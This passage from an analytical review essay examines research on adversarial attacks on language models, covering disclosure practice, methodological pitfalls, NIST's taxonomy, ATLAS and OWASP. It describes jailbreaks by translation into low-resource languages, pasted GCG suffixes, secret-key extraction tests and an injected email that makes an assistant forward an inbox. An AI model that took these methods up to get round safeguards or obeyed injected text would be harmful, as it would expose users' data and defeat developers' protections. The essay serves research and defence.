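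Of the 80 papers, 41 (51%) contained no discussion of ethics, and none declared a coordinated disclosure. In practice, 36% were closed-source, because they came with no code, the link was dead, or the repository held only a description.

Strict marking is unlikely to explain the ethics figure, since a paper needed only one relevant passage to pass, and even that could be fairly empty. Only 37% of the papers mentioned possible misuse of the work, and papers on backdoors did so most often. Some researchers wrote that nobody could misuse their defences, while another team worried that attackers would study its defence to find a way round it. The retest showed that this worry was better founded, since its attackers beat MELON more often once they had learned how it worked.

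Lent and colleagues follow the usual view in security that publishing code helps defenders more than attackers, because a determined criminal will find the time to rebuild an attack from its description but an overworked defender won't. This seems right for skilled attackers, but it is less convincing for the trolls in Chen and colleagues' threat model, who can't rebuild an attack but can run a downloaded program. Lent and colleagues leave room for such cases by asking authors to release code "when appropriate" and to explain why when they don't.

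More seriously, the study has no comparison group. Nobody coded 80 papers from security conferences in the same way, so the figures show how far NLP papers fall short of a norm but not how often security researchers meet it.

The sample is also limited to one archive. Lent and colleagues checked its coverage with a broader automated search, which found about 200 security papers at the main ACL venues, including 70 of their 80. That is good coverage of those venues, but the archive excludes papers such as TextFooler, which appeared at a general AI conference. Lent and colleagues also left out preprints because nobody had reviewed them, and feared that practice there might be much worse. In at least one prominent case it was better: Zou and colleagues report in their preprint that they warned four companies.

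### Whom to tell about a flaw in BERT

The complete absence of disclosure is more understandable given that many of the targets in these papers were models the researchers had trained themselves, or old open models such as BERT and its relative RoBERTa. If a researcher finds in 2024 that swapping two words fools a classifier built on BERT, it isn't obvious whom to tell or what they could do about it.

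Anyone can download BERT, and people have built it into products that Google, its developer, doesn't know about. Google could release a fixed version, but existing copies would stay the same, and their owners might never learn of the problem.

There may also be no single part of the model to patch. A programmer can often fix ordinary software by changing a few lines, but a model's weakness is spread across its parameters, and removing it may require expensive retraining. Word-swapping attacks also work on many other classifiers, so the flaw isn't specific to one company's model.

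Lent and colleagues add that NLP's own habits make disclosure harder. Reviewers like experiments that cover many models and languages. Software can run the same attack on thirty models overnight, but disclosure involves writing to people and answering their questions, which researchers can't automate in the same way.

They compare the problem with a thought experiment by Kohno and colleagues, in which researchers find a flaw in a medical implant whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Telling patients respects their right to know, but it may only frighten them, because nobody can repair the device. Kohno and colleagues show that respectable moral theories can support either telling patients or staying silent. The choice is easier for most language models, since the owner can switch to another model.

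Disclosure can still be useful when no fix exists. After researchers found links to images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a huge public dataset of image links, its makers took it offline. This did not change the models already trained on it, but their developers could now decide whether to retrain them or accept the risk.

For open models, Lent and colleagues recommend that researchers make a reasonable effort to alert someone, by posting a notice where the model is hosted or emailing the people who made it. Where full coordination is possible, they recommend that researchers make contact 60 to 90 days before publication and say in their paper that they did.

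All this makes the absence of reported disclosures less alarming. Telling Google about a flaw in a sentiment classifier built on BERT would have protected hardly anyone, and some researchers may have contacted a company without mentioning it in their paper. But a few of the papers attacked commercial models from OpenAI, which has staff to receive such reports, and those papers didn't mention disclosure either. Nasr and colleagues waited 90 days before publishing their attack on ChatGPT in 2023, which shows that disclosure can work for a language model when a company is there to respond.

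### The English problem

The sampled papers covered 22 languages in total, but 97% of the papers included English, and most used English alone. Only one paper studied a language that Lent and colleagues consider truly low-resource, meaning one with little text for training models. It described an attack that swaps syllables in Tibetan.

Poor support for a small language once harmed mainly its speakers. It now affects everyone, because attackers can get past a chatbot's safety training by translating a harmful request into a language that the training barely covered. Wei and colleagues would call this mismatched generalisation. Lent and colleagues also cite evidence that multilingual models are more vulnerable than English-only models to backdoors and to attacks that recover text from embeddings.

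Security researchers can usually test software on their own computers without anyone's consent, even if the licence forbids it, whereas NLP researchers who work with small or endangered languages increasingly expect to consult the speakers first, because outsiders have long taken data and given little back. A researcher who tests jailbreaks in such a language without asking may be treating it as a mere tool, but spending a year on consultation leaves the speakers with an unprotected system during that time.

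Lent and colleagues recommend both covering more languages and seeking consent, but they don't settle the matter. A security reviewer would probably never have raised it, which is a good argument for involving NLP researchers.

### Nine pitfalls in security papers

Security researchers have a longer tradition of disclosure, but their work with language models has problems too. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers published in 2023 and 2024 at four leading security conferences and four on software engineering. It checked them for nine pitfalls, meaning weaknesses in method that can make a result misleading or impossible to repeat.

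Fifteen researchers did the reviewing. Two of them read each paper separately and then compared notes, and a larger group settled 25 of the 648 judgements. Every paper had at least one pitfall. Where a pitfall was at least likely to be present, the authors of the paper had discussed it only 15.7% of the time. These were the five most common:

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers affected, at least probably | Papers that discussed it |
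|---|---|---|---|
| Model ambiguity | The paper doesn't identify the exact version of the model | 62 | 0 |
| Data leakage | The model may have seen the test data in training | 47 | 10 |
| Surrogate fallacy | The authors apply findings about one model to others they didn't test | 34 | 5 |
| Context truncation | The input is too long for the model, so part of it is lost | 24 | 10 |
| Prompt sensitivity | The result may depend on one fixed or poorly chosen wording | 23 | 5 |

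The other four were training on web data without checking for poisoning, trusting model-generated labels, training on model-generated text, and mistaking a model's use of irrelevant clues for real skill.

Evertz and colleagues showed that model ambiguity can greatly change a result. They gave models a secret key with instructions to protect it, then made 1,000 attempts to extract it using 16 kinds of attack. OpenAI had sold several dated versions of its models under the same name. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.63% of attempts, and a later version in 16.11%. If a researcher tested the later version without a defence and the earlier version with one, a defence that did nothing could appear to reduce successful attacks by 71%.

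Open models have a similar problem. People often compress them by storing each parameter with fewer bits, which is called quantisation. Evertz and colleagues tested two 4-bit versions of CodeLlama, a model for writing code. The version from Ollama revealed the key in 15.49% of attempts and the one from TheBloke in 58.16%, although a paper could describe either as "CodeLlama 7B, 4-bit".

They measured data leakage on a different task, spotting security flaws in program code. They trained a model on three standard code datasets, then trained it again with some of the test examples mixed in. Adding a fifth of the test examples raised the F1 score by 8 to 11 percentage points, and the score kept rising almost linearly as they added more. Researchers could easily present a gain of that size as an advance.

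It is less certain whether leakage inflated the published results. For 27 of the 47 affected papers, the reviewers judged leakage only likely, for example because the test data had been online before the model's training ended. Evertz and colleagues found no leakage when they tested for it. They gave seven models the first half of each of 100 code functions and 100 programmers' notes from one of the three collections, and no model could complete any of them, even approximately.

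Evertz and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the models hadn't trained on that collection. It is probably weaker evidence than that, because a model may retain little of a passage it has seen once, and much of what ChatGPT had memorised stayed hidden until Nasr and colleagues found a way to extract it. Evertz and colleagues tried to allow for such hidden memorisation by giving GPT-3.5 Turbo extra training to bring it out, and the model still recited nothing.

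Every paper had at least one pitfall, but a pitfall is a risk and not necessarily a mistake, and some are unavoidable when a company won't reveal its training data. With nine pitfalls to check for, and one of them affecting 62 papers, few papers could have avoided them all. The reviewers' independent judgements also agreed only moderately, at 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The low rate of discussion is a more serious criticism, because authors who can't avoid a problem can still mention it. Giving a model's exact version usually takes one line, and none of the 62 papers that left it out acknowledged doing so.

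About half of the 72 papers concern attacks on language models or the models' safety. The rest use language models as tools, for instance to find or repair flaws in software. Papers on repairing flaws had the most pitfalls. On average, 28% of the nine pitfalls were clearly present in these papers, compared with about 20% in papers on the security of the models themselves. The overall figures therefore make research on attacks look slightly worse than it is.

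### What practitioners see

Neither review covers whether the attacks in these papers resemble those that companies face. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) took up that question in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, a position paper by academic and industry researchers, presented at the first SaTML. They describe three cases: the defences of a large social network, phishing pages that got past a commercial detector, and a contest to evade detectors.

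The attackers mostly used simple methods. Phishers, for example, blurred or cropped a company's logo so that software wouldn't recognise it. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that security staff have given adversarial machine learning a low priority because the attacks they see don't require it. After reviewing recent papers from the top security conferences, they ask researchers to include both attackers' and defenders' costs in their threat models. Dalvi and colleagues had built their 2004 spam game around costs, but most later work left them out.

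Companies can describe only the attacks they notice, and they are more likely to notice crude ones, so their evidence has a bias that is hard to remove. An attacker who used gradients well might never appear in a case study. The contest is more informative in this respect because the organisers knew about every attempt.

In *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) compared researchers' assumptions about the attacker in the six most studied attacks with how 271 people in industry said they used AI. Every threat model applied to some real systems, but researchers often assumed that attackers had access to information that outsiders rarely have. Chen and colleagues had already criticised word-swapping attacks that need a filter's confidence scores for the same reason.

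A survey like this can show what attackers could reach but not what they do. Its respondents may also misjudge their own systems, and people who agree to a survey on AI security have probably thought about the subject more than most.

Chatbots have weakened the practitioners' objection in one respect. In 2022 it was reasonable to doubt that a spammer or a phisher would learn to compute gradients. With GCG, only one person has to compute them, and everyone else can paste in the resulting suffix. The practitioners' broader point has held up better, since the criminals in Greshake and colleagues' scenarios write their injections in plain English, and Microsoft's red team found that it didn't need gradients to break AI products.

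### What each community does well and badly

Lent and colleagues didn't assess whether experiments were sound, and Evertz and colleagues didn't count disclosures, so the two reviews can't support the conclusion that NLP researchers neglect ethics while security researchers neglect method. Software engineers also wrote some of the papers that Evertz and colleagues reviewed.

The choice of target explains part of the difference. NLP researchers tend to attack open models, which other people can download and test again years later. That is good for science, but it gives the researchers little practice at disclosure, because there is often nobody to notify. Security researchers are more likely to attack products that people use. Li and colleagues, for example, reported TextBugger to the companies whose services it fooled. Nobody can repeat those experiments exactly because the services have changed,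 so model ambiguity partly results from testing real products.

Researchers can reduce that drawback by recording the model version, the date and the settings, and by running the same attack on an open model as well. Nasr and colleagues did roughly this when they compared ChatGPT's output with that of smaller open models.

Each community also has knowledge that the other lacks. NLP researchers are better placed to judge whether an altered sentence keeps its meaning, and to notice that nearly all the evidence is in English. They have been slower to ask who would carry out an attack and what resources it would take. Security researchers are trained to ask this, but Apruzzese and colleagues found plenty to criticise in papers from top security conferences, so the training doesn't guarantee that a paper assumes a realistic attacker. Practitioners know what attackers do, but they can say little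 about attacks that nobody has tried yet, and their employers often keep what they know confidential.

Both reviews stop at the end of 2024, before most of the work on agents and before the retest of twelve defences. Both exclude preprints, and Evertz and colleagues also exclude workshop papers. Much of the most influential work on attacking language models, including GCG and indirect prompt injection, first appeared as a preprint or workshop paper. Neither review covers companies' internal testing, and by 2026 some of the best-equipped researchers in the field worked for the companies whose models they attacked. When these researchers find a flaw in their employer's model, they have no outside party to notify, and the company decides whether to disclose it.

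## The NIST taxonomy and the place of attacks within trustworthy AI

Both communities now use the word "trustworthy" for their work on attacks. NLP researchers hold a yearly workshop on trustworthy NLP, and the T in SaTML stands for "trustworthy". Security researchers had used the word mainly to mean "secure", but within a few years it also covered fairness, transparency and the environment.

### A security word with a growing meaning

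In 2018 the US National Science Foundation granted $9.98 million over five years to a Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, led by Patrick McDaniel of Penn State. The money came from a cybersecurity programme called Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace. According to Penn State, the center was to study the security risks of machine learning and develop ways to measure and reduce them. The announcement doesn't mention fairness or transparency. Percy Liang, who had helped write the distracting sentences that fooled reading comprehension systems, was a member of the center.

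The term "trustworthy machine learning" was still used loosely. The UVA Security Research Group's *Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning* uses it to describe the subject of a 2018 workshop titled "Dependable and Secure Machine Learning".

In Europe the word soon took on a much broader meaning. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the work of an expert group, call AI trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust. They set seven requirements:

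- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability.

Security comes under technical robustness and safety, one of the seven requirements. PANELFIT, a European project on data protection, explains that the expert group split this requirement into four parts: resilience to attack and security, a fallback plan and general safety, accuracy, and reliability. The first part covers the American center's whole subject.

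NIST gave security a more prominent place in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The first is being "valid and reliable", meaning that a system does its job accurately and consistently. The others are safety, security (paired with resilience), openness and accountability, explanations that people can understand, privacy, and fairness. A system is secure if it can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three categories that security researchers had long used.

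Attacks also fall under other headings in the framework. It lists the theft of training data as a security concern, but a person whose phone number leaks has lost privacy, which it lists separately. Robustness, which most attack papers try to measure, comes under "valid and reliable". A jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon could count under safety, because it endangers life, or under resilience, which the framework extends to misuse.

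### Three versions of one taxonomy

NIST has published three versions of its taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in two years. The table shows how quickly the taxonomy changed in response to language models.

| | Draft, March 2023 | Final version, January 2024 | New edition, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the authors worked | NIST and Northeastern University | NIST, Northeastern and the company Robust Intelligence | NIST, Northeastern, Cisco, and the US and UK AI institutes |
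| Ways of sorting attacks | Stage, goal, capability, knowledge | The same four, plus type of system | The same five |
| Goal added for generative systems | None | Abuse | Misuse enablement, in place of abuse |
| Treatment of language models | Mainly a privacy risk | A chapter on generative AI | A longer chapter, with a section on agents |

The draft appeared about three months after ChatGPT and six months after Willison named prompt injection, but it has no section on generative AI or prompt injection. In it, Vassilev and colleagues warn that language models may leak addresses and phone numbers from their training data. They thank the FBI, the National Security Agency and Germany's information security office, among others, for comments, so security agencies were reading the document from the start.

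In the final version, Vassilev and colleagues separated predictive systems, such as spam filters, from generative ones, such as chatbots. They also added abuse to the attacker's possible goals, defining it as repurposing a system's intended use for the attacker's own objectives, for example to write hate speech or malicious code. This definition has no clear boundary, since someone who gets propaganda from an unprotected model just by asking for it has arguably abused the system.

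The 2025 edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, fixed this by defining misuse enablement as deliberately getting around technical restrictions the owner has placed on a system's use, such as safety training. NIST therefore doesn't have to decide which outputs are harmful, much as Zou and colleagues had left that to the developers. The drawback is that a model released without restrictions by a careless developer can't be the target of a misuse attack, even though it might do more harm than a carefully protected one.

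The new edition also covers attackers who can change a model's parameters. They can train the model further to remove its refusals, so they don't need a clever prompt. Vassilev and colleagues are also pessimistic about stopping adversarial prompts. They cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. Testing can still make such prompts hard to find, but they suggest that organisations may need other protections when much depends on the model.

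The change of authors probably helped the taxonomy keep up, because Robust Intelligence, later part of Cisco, sold protection for AI systems and the two government institutes were testing leading models directly. It also gave each of them a say in the official vocabulary of its own field. The UK institute lists the work by Vassilev and colleagues as its own research, under "Red Team".

### Classifying a spam message, a jailbreak and an email

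Three familiar attacks illustrate the 2025 scheme. In the first, a spammer sends test messages to a shared filter, adding harmless words until one gets through. In the second, a user pastes a gibberish suffix into a commercial chatbot to make it answer a harmful request. In the third, a stranger sends an email telling an AI assistant to forward its owner's inbox.

| | Spam with added words | Jailbreak suffix | Injected email |
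|---|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Predictive | Generative | Generative |
| Stage | Deployment | Deployment | Deployment |
| Attacker's goal | Violate integrity | Enable misuse | Violate privacy |
| Capability | Query the filter and alter the message | Query the chatbot | Alter something the assistant will read |
| Knowledge | Black-box | White-box to find the suffix, black-box to use it | Black-box |
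| Name of the attack | Black-box evasion | Jailbreak, a kind of direct prompting attack | Indirect prompt injection |

All three attacks happen at deployment, after training has finished. If the spammer instead corrupted the mail used to train the filter, the attack would happen during training and would be poisoning.

The same technique can serve different goals, so Vassilev and colleagues list indirect prompt injection under several of them. An attacker could use an email to make an assistant give its owner a false summary of a document, which would violate integrity, or perform an endless task before answering, which would violate availability.

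The attacker's knowledge is also hard to classify for the suffix attack. Zou's search required the gradients of an open model, but someone who pastes the resulting suffix into another model needs to know nothing about either one. NIST's taxonomy has terms for both stages, but a single label for the whole attack would hide the difference between them.

The scheme leaves out some information defenders would want. It doesn't record how much effort an attack takes, which Lowd and Meek measured in test messages. It also doesn't sort attacks by victim, although Vassilev and colleagues point out that indirect injection often harms the system's own user. The distinction that Barreno and colleagues drew between targeted and indiscriminate attacks appears mainly in the names of particular kinds of poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately do not cover how an organisation should act on the evidence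 about attacks and defences. Someone responsible for an email assistant can therefore use the taxonomy to check whether they have overlooked a kind of attack, but not to decide which kind to deal with first.

The NIST taxonomy has not fully settled the vocabulary. Vassilev and colleagues set out to bridge differences in terminology between communities, and the 2025 edition gives each kind of attack a code. But NISTAML.018 is called "Prompt Injection" in the index and "Direct Prompting Attacks" in the chapter itself. A jailbreak is therefore a prompt injection according to the index but a direct prompting attack according to the chapter, which counts only some direct prompting attacks as prompt injections.

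### MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP list

Security staff often use two other catalogues, which are organised more around their work than around research papers. One is ATLAS, published by MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. ATLAS grew out of a table of attacks that MITRE released with Microsoft and other organisations in 2020. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. Each column covers one step of an operation, from scouting the target to doing the damage, and lists techniques for that step. Case studies show how attackers or researchers combined these techniques.

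In one case, researchers noticed that Proofpoint's email filter left its scores in message headers. They collected these scores, trained a copy of the filter, and used the copy to work out how to write emails that the real filter would rate more favourably. Under NIST's scheme, this would be evasion through a substitute model. ATLAS breaks this into steps, which is more useful to a defender because removing the scores from the headers would have stopped the attack early without any improvement to the model.

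ATLAS's case studies include real crimes, such as a tax fraud in China that relied on fooling a face recognition system, but many, like the Proofpoint case, are exercises by researchers. ATLAS is therefore better evidence of which attacks are possible than of which are common. Like companies' own accounts, it also covers only attacks that somebody noticed and was willing to describe.

OWASP, a volunteer organisation best known for its list of common flaws in web software, published its first Top 10 for language model applications in 2023. The 2025 version puts prompt injection first and treats jailbreaking as a form of it. Other entries describe developers' mistakes, such as "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. When an assistant forwards an inbox on a stranger's instructions, the attack is a prompt injection, but it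 can do so much damage only because the assistant has excessive agency. The spammer's attack doesn't fit the list, since an ordinary spam filter isn't a language model application.

OWASP also includes misinformation, which a chatbot can produce without any attacker. The 2024 version of NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, excludes accidental flaws and biased data because these are not intentional attacks, even though an attacker might exploit them. OWASP's choice is sensible for developers, because a customer who acts on an invented fact suffers the same loss whether or not somebody planned it. But OWASP's ranking reflects contributors' judgement more than incident counts, so it is weak evidence that the first item causes more harm than the fifth.

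### From "safety" to "security" in 2025

The title page of the 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues lists one author at the US AI Safety Institute and another at the UK AI Security Institute, which was also called a "Safety" institute until February 2025. NIST's page for the taxonomy records a corrected copy on 1 April, with affiliations updated to reflect company takeovers and "institutional renaming".

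The British government announced the new name on 14 February 2025. It said "security" better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks, including the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would set up, with the Home Office, a team on criminal misuse, and would not focus on freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said the institute's work would not change.

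The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected that the new remit left out bias. The criticism seems fair, because a model can treat some loan applicants unfairly without anyone attacking it, and an institute concerned with criminals and hostile states has little reason to look for such bias.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that censorship and regulation had been imposed "under the guise of national security" and would no longer limit innovators. The new center would still evaluate models for demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The government dropped "safety" from the name and did not replace it with "security", though much of the center's work still concerned security.

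The introduction to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) now explains that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these three subjects is an attack in NIST's sense. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) still listed the revision among its tasks.

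The new names changed little for people who study jailbreaks. The British institute tested the safeguards of leading models before and after February 2025. A jailbreak that helps someone make a weapon is a safety problem by the framework's definition because it threatens life, and it is easy to describe as a security problem because it involves a person trying to do harm. Researchers had disagreed since 2023 about whether jailbreaks are really security flaws. The governments didn't resolve this, but they made "security" the more useful word for anyone seeking their support.

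Work on failures without an attacker lost more. Hosseini and colleagues found that Perspective gave "You're not an idiot" a high toxicity score, an error that can silence an innocent commenter even when there is no attacker. This error and the misspelt insults both fit under a "trustworthy" or "safety" heading, but only the misspellings clearly fit under "security".

### What the properties have in common

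Shared funding supports the case for the trustworthy AI umbrella less than it appears to. UC San Diego's *$10M Grant from NSF Establishes Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes the center as part of a $78.2 million portfolio of more than 225 projects, on subjects including AI, cryptography, privacy and usability. The portfolio brought machine learning researchers together with cryptographers and network specialists, but all of the money was for cybersecurity, so it doesn't show that security and fairness researchers would gain from sharing a budget.

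Shared venues have a clearer benefit. A membership-inference test can be a privacy attack, a way to check for copyright infringement and a statistical exercise, so papers about such tests need reviewers who understand more than one of these areas. SaTML can supply them.

The best argument for treating attacks as part of trustworthy AI is that improving one property can damage another. Vassilev and colleagues report that systems optimised only for accuracy tend to do badly on robustness and fairness, and that systems optimised for robustness may be less accurate and less fair. They also find trade-offs between privacy and fairness, and between robustness and explainability. A researcher who measures only attack success will miss these losses.

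They recommend plotting the properties together. Suppose one classifier is right on 95% of ordinary inputs and 40% of attacked ones, and a second scores 90% and 60%. Neither is better on both measures, so the choice depends on what the classifier is for. A third that scores 88% and 55% is worse than the second on both, so the second is a Pareto improvement on it. The classifiers on which no other is a Pareto improvement make up the Pareto front. AgentDojo applies the same idea by reporting both useful tasks completed and successful attacks.

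A plot can rule out the third classifier, but it can't determine which of the other two to use. NIST acknowledges a similar limit for the seven characteristics in its framework. Analysis can show that a trade-off exists, but resolving it depends on the values at stake. A highly secure but unfair system is still undesirable. For a company deciding whether to use a model to screen job applicants, it helps to have security and fairness on the same list.

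### What changes when someone is attacking

The main objection to grouping attacks under trustworthy AI is that security involves an opponent. Suppose an auditor finds that a hiring model wrongly rejects 2% of men and 6% of women. If the model and the mix of applicants stay the same, the rates next month should be about the same, because the applicants aren't looking for the model's mistakes. Spammers do look for a filter's mistakes. A filter that misses 2% of spam this month may miss nearly all of it next month, because a spammer has found a list of words that make the filter classify spam as legitimate.

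The two problems therefore need different tests. A large random sample can give a good estimate of the hiring model's error rates. The filter has to be tested by someone who knows how it works and wants to beat it. The retest of twelve defences showed how much worse a defence can look against someone who adapts to it. An organisation that treats the seven characteristics as a checklist could easily test them all in the same way, and its security result would then mean very little.

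Transparency is also riskier when a system has attackers. Publishing how a hiring model works helps outsiders find unfairness without making it worse. Outsiders can also test a defence better if they know how it works, but so can attackers, and few defences for language models yet meet Kerckhoffs' standard of staying secure when the attacker knows the design.

This difference is real, but it doesn't cleanly separate security from the other properties on the list. In training-data extraction, an attacker violates someone's privacy. Job applicants may learn which phrases a hiring model scores highly and start using them, and a company that dislikes an auditor's measure of fairness may look for one that makes its model look better. People can turn almost any measured property into a contest if they have enough to gain. Carlini and colleagues' reasons for studying the worst case also apply to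 systems that no one is attacking.

Vassilev and colleagues call the study of attacks "neither a complete solution to, nor a subset of, any one" of the properties of trustworthy AI, and they leave the exact relationship for later work. That is more accurate than placing the whole study under "secure and resilient", since an attacker can also damage privacy, safety or fairness.

NIST has also begun to treat AI security as ordinary cybersecurity. Its draft Cyber AI Profile adds priorities for AI to the general framework that organisations already use to manage computer security, according to Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*. The law firm thinks regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs could come to use the profile as a benchmark for whether a company took enough care.

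Using both frameworks makes sense because they help with different decisions. A hospital choosing a system to sort patients' messages needs the broad list, since a system that resists every attack but regularly misreads patients with poor English would be a bad purchase. The engineers who then protect the system need a threat model and someone to try to break in.
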